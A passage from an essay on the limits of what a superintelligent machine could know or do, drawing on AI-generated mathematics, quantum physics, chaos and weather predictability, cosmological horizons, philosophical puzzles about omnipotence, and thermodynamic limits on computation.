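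Seven months later, a model from the same company disproved an Erdős conjecture that was still open. It concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had believed arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible, but the model found an infinite family of better ones. OpenAI reports that outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

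The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on October 6, 2026 allow a much broader comparison between a machine and humanity as a whole. An unreleased model wrote them after OpenAI had given it about 4,000 open problems, and OpenAI grouped them into 372 families of results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, collected the figures:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Families of results, as a share of the problems posed | About 9% |
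| Full solutions, by OpenAI's count | 63% of the 372 |
| Solutions of special cases, by OpenAI's count | 27% of the 372 |
| Results with a complete Lean certificate | 42% of the 372, or about 156 |
| Manuscripts withdrawn within days | 3 |
| Manuscripts repaired within days | 14 |

All three withdrawals came from one wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal check. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious,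 among the proofs without certificates.

A Lean certificate is strong evidence, but it shows only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement expresses the original problem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for the new results.

OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, shows why it matters that the Lean code matches the written proof. In September the company announced a proof that solutions of these equations can break down in finite time. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the code didn't correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

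Even experts find many of the manuscripts hard to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The knowledge reading requires only that the machine reliably returns the right answer, not that people can follow its explanation. By that standard, a proof must be correct but need not be readable, so a certified proof that nobody understands still counts.

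If the certified results hold up, they are good evidence for the relative version within mathematics, because no human mathematician is known to have solved anything like 150 open problems across so many fields at once. The model's failure on about nine problems in ten doesn't count against it in this comparison, because people hadn't solved those problems either. The results may also have been cheap, since Leech and colleagues estimate the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result, based on OpenAI's own figures. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model and reproduce the results.

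Mathematics may also suit machines unusually well, because a computer can check a proof using software such as Lean. Nobody has an equivalent way to verify which treatment is best for the ill man.

None of these results weakens the proofs against the absolute version. If Lean is consistent, it meets Gödel's three conditions, so some truths about whole numbers will never have a certificate based on its present axioms. Some of the roughly 3,600 problems the model didn't solve might be of this kind, since mathematicians have shown that the usual axioms can't settle certain famous questions about infinite sets. The others may just be hard. No program can always tell the two kinds apart, because a program that could would also solve the halting problem.

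## Can everything be known? Limits from physics

In an 1814 essay on probability, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect, now called Laplace's demon, that could calculate the whole past and future from the present. He argued that people need probabilities because they know so much less than the demon would, and he didn't expect anyone to match it.

To predict as the demon does, a machine would need the exact present state of the world, the laws that turn each state into the next, and enough computing power to apply them. Wolpert's theorem implies that even with all three, a machine inside the world would get some predictions wrong, though these may be predictions nobody needs. Physics also limits predictions that people care about. Suppose the ill man goes home for the spring, and on 1 April his daughter asks the machine whether 10 May will be dry, so that he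 can sit in the garden, and whether he will still want to.

### What a machine can measure

Werner Heisenberg discovered in 1927 that a particle's position and momentum (its mass times its velocity) can't both be exact. If Δx is the spread in position and Δp the spread in momentum, then Δx × Δp is at least ħ/2, where ħ is a constant of nature, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. If an electron's position is certain to within the width of an atom, its velocity is uncertain by at least 580 kilometres per second. The rule hardly affects large objects. If a one-gram tablet's position is certain to within a thousandth of a millimetre, the minimum uncertainty in its velocity amounts to a drift of less than two billionths of a metre in a billion years.

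On the standard view, no electron has an exact position and an exact momentum at the same time, so better instruments wouldn't help. The most the demon could know is the electron's quantum state, which gives the probability of every possible measurement result. For example, about half the atoms in a dose of technetium-99m, which doctors inject before some scans, decay within six hours. A machine that knew the quantum state of every atom could predict that fraction, but not which atoms would decay.

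A machine also can't determine an unknown quantum state by measuring it, because a measurement usually changes the state. It can't get around this by making many copies first and measuring a different property of each, because physicists proved in 1982 that an unknown quantum state can't be copied (the no-cloning theorem).

Suppose a copier works correctly on an electron whose spin is up and on one whose spin is down. An electron can also be in an equal combination of the two, which gives "up" in half of all measurements. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the copier acts on each part of a combination as it would on that part alone. It therefore turns "up plus down" into "up-up plus down-down", and measuring the two electrons always gives the same result for both. The copier has failed, because measurements of two real copies would be independent and would differ half the time.

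The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from copying ordinary information. A hospital can copy the man's blood test or genome any number of times, because the states that record them are like plain "up" and "down". Someone who prepared a quantum state can also prepare another by repeating the same steps.

### Determinism that nobody can use

Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about the world, and on some interpretations the present does fix the future.

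| Interpretation | Does the present fix the future? | Why an observer inside the world gets only probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (Copenhagen) | No | Measurement results are random. |
| Objective collapse | No | Quantum states collapse at random, whether or not anyone measures them. |
| Pilot wave | Yes | Nobody can learn the particles' positions precisely enough. |
| Many worlds | Yes | Every possible result occurs, and different versions of the observer see different ones. |

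In pilot-wave theory, which Louis de Broglie proposed in 1927 and David Bohm revived in 1952, every particle always has an exact position, and a wave guides its movement. The starting positions determine which technetium atom decays first. But measuring devices are made of particles too, and if all the particles started out distributed as quantum mechanics predicts, nobody inside the world can learn their positions more precisely than Heisenberg's uncertainty principle allows. Anyone who could learn them more precisely could send signals faster than light.

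Under the many-worlds interpretation, a machine that calculated the entire future still couldn't tell the daughter whether she will see an atom decay, because one version of her will and another won't.

If pilot-wave theory is correct, there is already a truth about which atom will decay next, but no machine can learn it in time, so the absolute version of the knowledge reading is false. If decay is random, the machine may not be missing anything. Some philosophers hold that there is no truth yet about an event that nothing has settled. If they are right, a machine that knew all the probabilities would know everything there was to know about the decay. It would still be ignorant of any quantum state that it could neither prepare nor copy.

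### Chaos

Small measurement errors matter in a chaotic system because they grow exponentially. If an error starts at size *e* and doubles every two days, it reaches *e* × 2^(*t*/2) after *t* days.

Suppose a forecast is useful until its error reaches some fixed size. If engineers make the measurements a thousand times more accurate, the error has to double about ten more times to reach that size, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. At two days per doubling, the forecast stays useful for about twenty more days. The next thousandfold improvement adds only another twenty. To see a whole year further, engineers would have to improve the measurements by a factor of about 10⁵⁵. A thermometer accurate to a tenth of a degree would have to become accurate to 10⁻⁵⁶ degrees.

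Quantum uncertainty rules out improvements like that. Chaos can amplify uncertainty about atoms until it affects forecasts of storms. For example, if a machine knew the position of every parcel of air to within the width of an atom, and errors doubled every two days, the uncertainty would reach a thousand kilometres after 53 doublings, or about three and a half months.

How soon this happens depends on the system. The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position would grow to only about 150 metres in ten million years, but to 150 million kilometres in a hundred million years. So although the solar system is chaotic too, astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead.

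### Lorenz's horizon

If errors double in a fixed time, a forecaster can predict as far ahead as she likes by continuing to improve the measurements. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that weather is harder to predict than this, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones.

*The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains the argument with a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes ten kilometres wide and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose observations are perfect and the model can forecast large storms seven days ahead. A bigger computer then makes it possible to halve the width of the boxes. The smallest features in the model are now half the size, and if errors in them grow twice as fast, they take half as long to spoil the forecast. Halving the width therefore extends the forecast by three and a half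 days, and halving it again adds half of that.

| Times the boxes have halved | Width of a box | Reach of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 km | 7 days |
| 1 | 5 km | 10.5 days |
| 2 | 2.5 km | 12.25 days |
| 3 | 1.25 km | about 13.1 days |
| 10 | about 10 m | about 13.99 days |

The total is (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) × 7, which never exceeds 14 days. After ten halvings, all later halvings together would add about ten minutes. The 14-day limit depends on the assumed ratio. If each halving added 80% as much as the one before, the limit would be 35 days.

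The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of air, are deterministic, so a perfect description of the starting state should give a perfect forecast. Lorenz claimed that any initial error, however small, limits the forecast to roughly the same horizon. Palmer noted in 2024 that nobody had proved this for the Navier–Stokes equations. The question is related to whether solutions to these equations can break down. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have proved that they can, but the proof is disputed and, even if correct, doesn't by itself establish Lorenz's horizon.

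The halvings also can't go on forever in real air, because friction smooths away eddies smaller than about a millimetre. In *The real butterfly effect*, Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) concluded that simulations and operational forecasts support Lorenz's claim for disturbances much smaller than a storm but much larger than a millimetre. They also found that the effect comes and goes, and that forecasters can often tell when it will be strong by running many forecasts from slightly different starting conditions and seeing how quickly they diverge. A machine that measured the air more finely than its smallest eddies might be able to forecast past the horizon, but it would have to cover about 5 × 10²⁷ cubic millimetres in the lowest ten kilometres of the atmosphere.

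### How firm is the two-week estimate?

Meteorologists usually put the limit of weather prediction at about two weeks. This estimate comes from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in one of the first global models of the atmosphere. Lorenz (1975) cautioned that the theory shows that predictability must decay but not how fast, and that the first ideas about the rate came from very simple models. In later simulations, errors levelled off after about 17 days at middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

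Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the limit with GraphCast, a neural network that learned to forecast from decades of past weather. They ran GraphCast from 732 starting times in 2020, compared each forecast with the actual weather, and then adjusted the description of the starting weather, step by step, to reduce the error. At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error on average, and all 732 improved by at least 77%. In 61 cases they extended the adjustment to 32 days. Those forecasts stayed useful, by a common standard, for 27.5 days and were measurably better than ordinary ones for 33 days.

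Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments used the weather that the forecasts were supposed to predict. Vonich and Hakim present the forecasts as proof that suitable starting descriptions exist. They argue that if a description of today's weather leads to a good forecast of the next month, the large-scale atmosphere must be predictable for at least that long.

The argument works only if the adjustments corrected mistakes about the weather, but they might instead have compensated for mistakes in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting conditions to a second network, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. Pangu-Weather couldn't use all the adjusted information, but the gap suggests that much of the improvement was specific to GraphCast.

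In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), Vonich and Hakim adjusted the GraphCast model instead of the starting weather. This reduced its error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting weather, so a good fit isn't enough to tell which of the two was wrong. When they accepted changes to the starting weather only if those changes also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts, the reduction in GraphCast's error fell from 79% to 31%. They also fitted a separate correction to the model for each day and got an even closer match, probably in part by fitting chance details of each case. They now say that this casts doubt on their earlier reading of the 30-day result.

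*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that small errors do not grow rapidly in weather networks because the training data leave out small, fast features of the weather. The version of Pangu-Weather that advances a day at a time makes useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that advances an hour at a time has learned from finer detail, and its small errors grow much faster, almost as in a physical simulation, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. So a network can forecast well because it leaves out the process that Lorenz described, and slow error growth in GraphCast is weak evidence about the atmosphere.

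Without hindsight, neural networks still forecast the weather well for only about two weeks. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine of them for a simulated year each and found that many eventually became unstable, drifted or stopped reproducing the seasons. Exactly how far ahead weather can be predicted remains uncertain, but the daughter cannot yet use any machine on 1 April to find out whether it will rain on 10 May.

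Laplace's demon also knew the past, and a machine that knew everything would have to know it too. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks to run the weather backwards. One of these gave useful reconstructions of only the previous 6.5 days, while a separate network of the same design, trained to run forwards, made useful forecasts for 9.1 days. Running the physical equations backwards works far worse, because friction and mixing erase differences as time goes forward and so magnify every error in reverse. If the man's tea went cold last Tuesday, the machine couldn't work out how hot the tea had been from the temperature of his kitchen today.

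### Horizons in space

The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so light from sufficiently distant places hasn't had time to reach us. Because space has expanded while light travelled, the most distant matter we could have received light from is now about 46 billion light-years away. This boundary, called the particle horizon, moves outwards, so more matter becomes observable over time.

Waiting won't reveal everything, however, because the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If it continues as the standard model of cosmology predicts, light that leaves a galaxy more than roughly 17 billion light-years away today will never arrive here. Sending machines to look wouldn't help, since neither they nor their reports could cross the gap. If anything is happening beyond that distance now, no machine on Earth will ever learn about it by observation.

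The speed of light also limits exact predictions over much shorter distances. Anything that can affect the man a year from now must be within one light-year of him today. To be certain of his condition in a year, the machine would have to know the current state of everything within that distance. But information from one light-year away takes a year to arrive, so the machine wouldn't have all the data until the year was over. Very little at that distance matters to a man in a garden. A machine that ignores it will almost always be right, which is good enough for his doctors but not for the absolute version.

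### More world than memory

In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on how much information fits into a region of space. A sphere of radius *R* that contains energy *E* holds at most 2π*RE*/(ħ*c* ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. For an object with the mass and size of a human brain, this comes to about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits.

Bekenstein's bound partly helps the machine, because it makes the description of a whole brain finite. In classical physics, a full description of even one particle's position could have infinitely many digits. The actual number of bits is also much smaller than the bound's maximum. Singling out one arrangement of the molecules in a brain-sized mass of water at body temperature takes about 6 × 10²⁶ bits. That is still about 600,000 times a deliberately high estimate of what all the world's computers could store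 in 2001.

In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated what the observable universe could do as a computer. Its energy limits how many operations it could have performed, and its entropy limits how many bits it could hold. He found that its matter could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang, on about 10⁹⁰ bits. Gravity might raise the number of bits to 10¹²⁰, but physicists would need a quantum theory of gravity to be sure. Even this computer couldn't have tried every combination of 400 drugs, which would take about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ tests.

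A machine is only one part of the universe, so it has fewer bits than the whole. Suppose a world consists of three lamps, each on or off, and one lamp is the machine's entire memory. The world has eight possible states and the memory has two, so at least one memory state must stand for four or more states of the world, which the machine can't tell apart. In general, a memory of *M* bits has 2^*M* states, too few to give each of the 2^*N* states of an *N*-bit world its own record if *M* is smaller than *N*. A machine could avoid this limit only by being the entire world.

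The best reply to the counting argument is that a machine can work out what it hasn't stored, as a pocket calculator does. If the universe began in a simple state and follows deterministic laws, a short program might generate its whole history. The counting argument can't rule this out, because it shows only that most possible worlds have no such program. If the memory is ten bits too small to give every possible world its own record, fewer than one world in a thousand can have one.

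A short program could still take too long to run. Lloyd's figures are also the minimum resources that a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe accurately. A machine made from part of the universe couldn't finish the simulation before the events it was simulating happened. If the many-worlds interpretation is right, the program would also generate every branch, and the machine would need much more information to find the branch that contains the man and his daughter.

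### Could a machine predict a person?

The daughter's second question, whether her father would still want to sit in the garden, requires a prediction about a person. Aaronson (2013) asks in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* whether physics allows an outside observer to scan a person's brain, copy it and predict what the person will do. He considers the question unsolved.

The observer has to obey the laws of physics, unlike Laplace's demon, and mustn't destroy the brain. Niels Bohr suggested in 1932 that anyone who tried to trace the role of every atom in an animal's organs would kill the animal first. To count as predicting someone, the observer must give reliable probabilities, but doesn't need to name each choice in advance. If the man says yes at random on four days out of five, then a prediction of "80% yes" is a complete success. A radioactive atom is predictable in this sense,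 and Aaronson thinks the weather arguably is too, because forecasters can give accurate probabilities despite chaos. He asks whether people are so unpredictable that nobody could even find the right probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty.

Aaronson's case for taking the possibility seriously combines several of the limits above. When a nerve cell is on the verge of firing, whether it fires might depend on a few charged atoms passing through its membrane. Chaos in the brain could amplify that small difference into a different decision. The movement of the atoms could depend on a quantum state, which the no-cloning theorem prevents an observer from copying. If that state goes back to the early universe and nobody has ever measured it, there may be no basis for assigning probabilities to it. Aaronson calls such states freebits. He remains sceptical of this picture and claims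 only that it is coherent and that experiments could refute it by showing that people are as predictable as a computer with a random-number generator.

The opposing view is that the processes that matter in the brain are classical. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the brain's warm, wet environment would destroy combinations of quantum states in its nerve cells within about 10⁻¹³ seconds or less, whereas the cells take at least a thousandth of a second to do anything. This is a strong argument against the idea that the brain is a quantum computer. It is a weaker argument against Aaronson, whose view requires only that a microscopic event occasionally affects the outcome, not that these combinations last.

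A better argument against him is that brains have to work reliably despite constant molecular noise, so what a few atoms do should rarely decide anything important. Perhaps only the strengths of the connections between nerve cells matter. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections, so recording each strength in ten bits would take about 10¹⁵ bits, hundreds of billions of times fewer than a full description of its molecules. An observer could copy those bits freely, since the no-cloning theorem doesn't apply to them. Noise would still make some choices random, but the observer could give their probabilities.

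Nobody has scanned a living human brain in that detail and tried, so the question is still open. A convincing simulation of *a* person wouldn't settle it. Aaronson distinguishes simulating something brain-like that can hold a conversation from simulating one particular brain. A machine might talk exactly like the ill man and still be wrong about what he will want on 10 May.

If Aaronson's doubts are justified, the absolute version is false for people as well as for distant galaxies. The relative version is much less vulnerable to them, because in this case it only requires the machine to give better probabilities than the man's daughter, who can't measure his atoms either.

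### How far ahead of people a machine could get

The other limits from physics (Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the speed of light and the shortage of memory) also apply to people as much as to machines, so they can't stop a machine from knowing more than all people together. But chaos can keep the machine's lead small. If errors double every two days, a machine whose measurements are a thousand times better than anyone else's can predict only about twenty days further ahead.

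Takahashi (2023) similarly argues in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* that extra computing power generally brings only a logarithmic benefit, because the work needed for many problems grows so fast with their size. A machine slightly better at prediction therefore wouldn't reliably outmanoeuvre its rivals. Takahashi thinks it would need to be ahead by orders of magnitude. He is describing a general tendency, and a better algorithm can sometimes help more than a faster computer.

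Past Lorenz's horizon, a machine may have no advantage in predicting whether a particular day will be dry. It can still do better on coarser questions. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) built a network that forecasts only the slowly changing parts of the weather and discards the details that nobody can predict. Its results are comparable to those of the leading physics-based system, and better by several measures for the fifth and sixth weeks ahead. On 1 April, the daughter might learn from such a forecast that the second week of May is likely to be warmer than usual, but she would have to ask again in late April to find out about the rain.

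## Can everything be done? Limits from physics and logic

If the singularity is the point at which technology can do everything, the ill man's family could ask the machine to make it so that he had never fallen ill, rather than just to cure him. Philosophers have argued about such requests for centuries, because theologians claimed that God can do everything.

### The paradox of the stone

Could an all-powerful being make a stone too heavy for it to lift? If it can't, there is something it can't do. If it can, there also seems to be something it can't do, namely lift the stone. The same puzzle applies to a machine that is supposed to be able to do everything.

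The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* points out a gap in the second half of the argument. A machine that could make such a stone but never does can still lift every existing stone. The paradox is therefore a problem only for a being that must always be all-powerful, as theologians traditionally said of God. The ability reading requires only that technology be able to do everything at some point. A machine could have unlimited power on Monday, use it to make the stone on Tuesday, and have slightly less power from then on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* gives a similar solution for any being that could lose its power. For a being that couldn't lose it, a stone too heavy to lift is impossible.

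The paradox of the stone therefore doesn't refute the ability reading, but simpler requests do. No machine can draw a round square.

### Power over what is possible

René Descartes held that God could have made it false that twice four is eight. The stone paradox wouldn't limit a machine with this kind of power, because the machine could make a stone it couldn't lift and then lift it. But if the machine could make twice four equal nine, it would be possible for twice four to be nine, and that is impossible. Nearly all philosophers have rejected Descartes's view for reasons like this.

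The usual solution comes from the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. In *Whether God is omnipotent?*, he argued that power covers only what is possible, and that anything is possible if its description contains no contradiction. On this view, being unable to make a round square is not a weakness in God, because there is no such task to perform. Aquinas also warned against defining omnipotence as the ability to do everything within God's power, since everyone can do whatever is within their own power.

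In 1963 the philosopher George Mavrodes argued that "a stone too heavy for an all-powerful being to lift" is a contradiction, so failing to make one is no limitation. Frankfurt (1998), in *The Logic of Omnipotence*, complained that Mavrodes offered only references to Aquinas to support the principle that being unable to do something contradictory is no limitation. A more specific problem is that "making something its maker can't lift" is not a contradiction, since builders do it whenever they pour a concrete floor. If an all-powerful machine must be able to perform every possible action, it must be able to make something it can't lift.

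Many philosophers therefore define unlimited power by outcomes rather than actions. The machine can bring about a floor too heavy for its own maker to lift, by getting a builder to pour one. But some outcomes that involve no contradiction still seem beyond any power. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia is a raindrop's having fallen in the past, which nobody can bring about now. Similarly, the machine may be able to cure the man, but it can't change the fact that he was ill. On some accounts of free will, it also can't cause his daughter to decide freely to visit him, because a decision that something else caused would not be free.

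The definition could exclude whatever a particular being can't possibly do, but this brings back the problem Aquinas noticed. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga discussed an imaginary being, later named McEar, who by his nature can only scratch his ear. If he can do that, he can do everything possible for him, so he is all-powerful under this definition.

A further limit applies if there are two machines. Suppose both can do everything, and one tries to move a feather while the other tries to keep it still. At least one must fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that two all-powerful agents can't coexist, though the philosopher Richard Swinburne disagrees. Two perfectly good and all-knowing agents might never want to oppose each other, but even they could freely choose different outcomes when both are equally good. So if two companies built rival machines, at most one could satisfy the absolute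 version of the ability reading.

### What physics allows

To describe what technology could do, it makes more sense to ask what the laws of physics allow than what can be described without contradiction. "The man travels to the Andromeda galaxy and returns by teatime" contains no contradiction, but Andromeda is 2.5 million light-years away, so even light could not make the trip in time.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch claims that people can achieve anything the laws of physics don't forbid, given the right knowledge. Suppose the laws allowed some transformation of matter, but no technology could ever bring it about, however much people knew. Deutsch argues that this failure would be a regularity in nature that scientists could test, so it would itself be a law of physics. That contradicts the assumption that the laws allowed the transformation.

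The claim is encouraging for the ill man. His body was healthy two years ago, so physics allows a healthy arrangement of its atoms. A cure also requires getting from the present arrangement to a healthy one without killing him, but no known law rules that out.

Deutsch's argument comes close to making the claim true by definition, because it counts any permanent failure as a law. Some failures might instead result from circumstances, such as a shortage of matter within reach, and physicists don't usually call those laws. The claim is also conditional on having the necessary knowledge, and it leaves open whether anybody will ever find it. To compare scenarios, Takahashi assumes, without arguing for it, the stronger claim that any technology physics doesn't prohibit *will* exist if people invest enough resources.

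Technological maturity comes closest to defining the state that Deutsch's claim points towards. Bostrom (2013) defined it as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a society in this condition, where nobody needs to work and people can use technology to reshape human nature at will, and asks what they would do with their lives.

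### A threshold or a ceiling?

Technology either can or can't cure a particular disease, but many other abilities come in degrees. For these, the laws of physics often set a limit that technology can approach but never reach. For example, as a spacecraft approaches the speed of light, each further gain in speed requires more energy.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Energy to accelerate one kilogram to it |
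|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules |
| 99% | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules |
| 99.9% | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ joules |
| 99.99% | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ joules |
| 100% | No amount is enough |

The last step before 100% of the speed of light more than triples the energy needed and makes the spacecraft less than 0.1% faster. An engineer could reach any speed in the table except 100%.

Bostrom's definition avoids this difficulty because it requires only capabilities *close to* the maximum. A spacecraft could cross a threshold such as "at least 99% of the speed of light". But no physical law makes 99% a better threshold than 90% or 99.9%, so somebody has to choose how close is close enough, and the date of the singularity depends on that choice. Vinding, in *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, proposes a more practical test. He describes futures with "end-state technologies", which nobody can improve further in practice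 in areas such as computing, materials and speed of travel. He excludes improvements that would take absurd amounts of energy. If progress stopped because no further gain was worth the resources it required, people would have some reason to call that moment a threshold, although what counts as absurd depends on what they want.

Doing one thing can also rule out doing another. A tonne of fuel might be enough to heat the man's town for a winter or to launch a satellite, but not both. The claim that technology can do any one possible thing is therefore weaker than the claim that it can do all possible things together, and only the weaker claim could be true.

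### Energy and heat

The law of conservation of energy limits what any machine can get from its fuel. By Einstein's formula, E = mc², one kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, the most that a kilogram of any fuel can release. If engineers could convert all of it into electricity, it would run a one-gigawatt data centre for a little under three years. Splitting the nuclei in a kilogram of uranium-235 releases less than a thousandth of that energy, enough to supply a gigawatt of heat for about 22 hours.

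The second law of thermodynamics is stricter. Under it, the entropy of an isolated system, roughly the disorder of its parts, never decreases except by tiny chance fluctuations. As a result, no engine can turn all the heat it receives into useful work. The maximum share is 1 − *T*c/*T*h, where *T*h is the temperature of the heat source and *T*c the temperature of the surroundings, both measured from absolute zero. For steam at 600°C and cooling water at 20°C, the maximum is 1 − 293/873, or 66%. Good coal-fired power stations already achieve more than 45%, so no future technology can get 50% more work from the same steam. An engine can approach 66% only by running more and more slowly, and at the limit it would deliver no power.

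The second law of thermodynamics allows a machine to repair the man's liver indefinitely, as long as the repairs have a supply of energy and somewhere to release the heat. A living body is not isolated. It takes in food and gives off heat, so its own entropy can fall while the total rises. People sometimes miss this and conclude that the law makes bodily decay inevitable.

### The cost of erasing a bit

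The second law of thermodynamics also applies to computers. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature.

Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0 without keeping a record. Two different starting states lead to the same result. But under the basic laws of physics, two different states never become one, so the difference between them must survive somewhere. Without a record in the computer, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

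At a room temperature of 300 kelvin (27°C), erasing one bit takes at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A one-gigawatt data centre running at this minimum could erase about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. Takahashi gives a 2017 figure of about 10⁻¹⁷ joules for one switching operation in a modern computer. At that energy, the same data centre could perform 10²⁶ operations a second. The gap is a factor of about 3,500, or nearly twelve doublings in efficiency.

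Refrigerating the computer doesn't help much. Erasing a bit at 3 kelvin releases a hundredth of the heat it would at 300 kelvin, but the data centre then has to pump that heat into its warmer surroundings. Even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move each joule from 3 kelvin to 300, which brings the total back to what it was at room temperature. Operators could save energy only by moving the computer somewhere cold, such as deep space.

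A better way to avoid this heat is to stop erasing information. John von Neumann wrongly guessed that every logical operation must release this much heat. An operation that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 loses no information, because the input can be worked out from the output. AND does lose information, because it gives 0 for three of the four possible pairs of inputs, and the pair can't be worked out from that 0. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any calculation using only reversible steps, by keeping enough of the intermediate results to run backwards. In principle, such a computer could recover nearly all the energy it uses.

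Landauer's bound therefore limits how much information a computer can erase with a given amount of energy, not how much it can compute. But every real computer makes errors, and correcting them requires erasing the information about what went wrong. Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste less energy than ordinary ones, but Takahashi considers it uncertain when reversible computers will be widely available.

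### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Physics limits the speed of even a computer that wastes no energy. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Lloyd calculated the maximum speed of a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, which he called the ultimate laptop.

To perform an operation, such as turning a 0 into a 1, part of the computer has to move from one physical state to another that a measurement could distinguish from the first. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy *E* needs at least πħ/2*E* of time to do this, where ħ is the constant in Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, so it can perform at most 2*E*/πħ operations a second. Dividing the energy among many processors makes each proportionally slower, so the total stays the same. If the computer could use all the energy in its kilogram of matter, it would perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

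The memory of such a computer would be a plasma at more than 500 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. To avoid overheating, the computer would have to make fewer than one error in ten billion operations, and even then it would need to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the total output of the Sun. Lloyd stresses that there is no guarantee anyone will ever reach these limits. For a kilogram of ordinary matter, he gives a lower figure of about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, assuming that each atomic nucleus stores a bit and the computer operates on the bits through normal electrical forces.

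A single AI chip in 2026 performs very roughly 10¹⁶ simple arithmetic operations a second. The next table shows how many times its speed would have to double.

| Computer | Operations a second | Doublings from a 2026 chip | Time at one doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kilogram of ordinary matter | 10⁴⁰ | about 80 | 160 years |
| Ultimate laptop | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | about 115 | 230 years |

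The starting figure is rough. One arithmetic operation takes perhaps a thousand of the elementary operations that Lloyd counts, which would reduce both counts by ten doublings. A chip with its board and cooling can also weigh more than a kilogram, but being off by a factor of two changes the count by only one doubling. Vinding similarly estimates that computing could reach its physical limits within about 250 years if present growth continued.

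That condition is very uncertain. Lloyd called Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". He calculated that if progress continued at its 2000 pace, computers would process information atom by atom after two decades. More than two decades later, ordinary chips still use many atoms for each bit.

Even this speed wouldn't be enough to find the best combination of drugs for the ill man by testing every one. If the laptop tested one combination per operation, it could test all the combinations of 193 drugs in a year, but the full list of 300 drugs would take about 10³² years.

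### Galaxies that nobody can reach

A machine that needs more energy or matter than the Earth can supply could look for more in space. But the accelerating expansion of space, which hides distant events from view, also limits how far a machine can travel.

The expansion of space puts galaxies beyond a certain distance out of reach, even for a spacecraft travelling at almost the speed of light. This can be shown on a map whose scale changes as space expands, so that distant galaxies keep their places on it. The spacecraft covers a certain distance on the map while space doubles in size. The next doubling takes about as long, but each centimetre of the map now stands for twice the distance, so the spacecraft covers only half as much of the map. Then it covers a quarter as much, then an eighth. The total, 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds 2, so the spacecraft never reaches a galaxy more than twice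 as far away on the map as the distance it covered during the first doubling.

In the real universe the doubling time is still changing, so cosmologists calculate the total distance on the map as an integral. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) uses the integral of *v*/*a*(*t*) over time, where *v* is the spacecraft's speed and *a*(*t*) is the size of the universe relative to today. For a journey at light speed that starts now, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the result at about 16.5 billion light-years. He calls everything within this distance the affectable universe.

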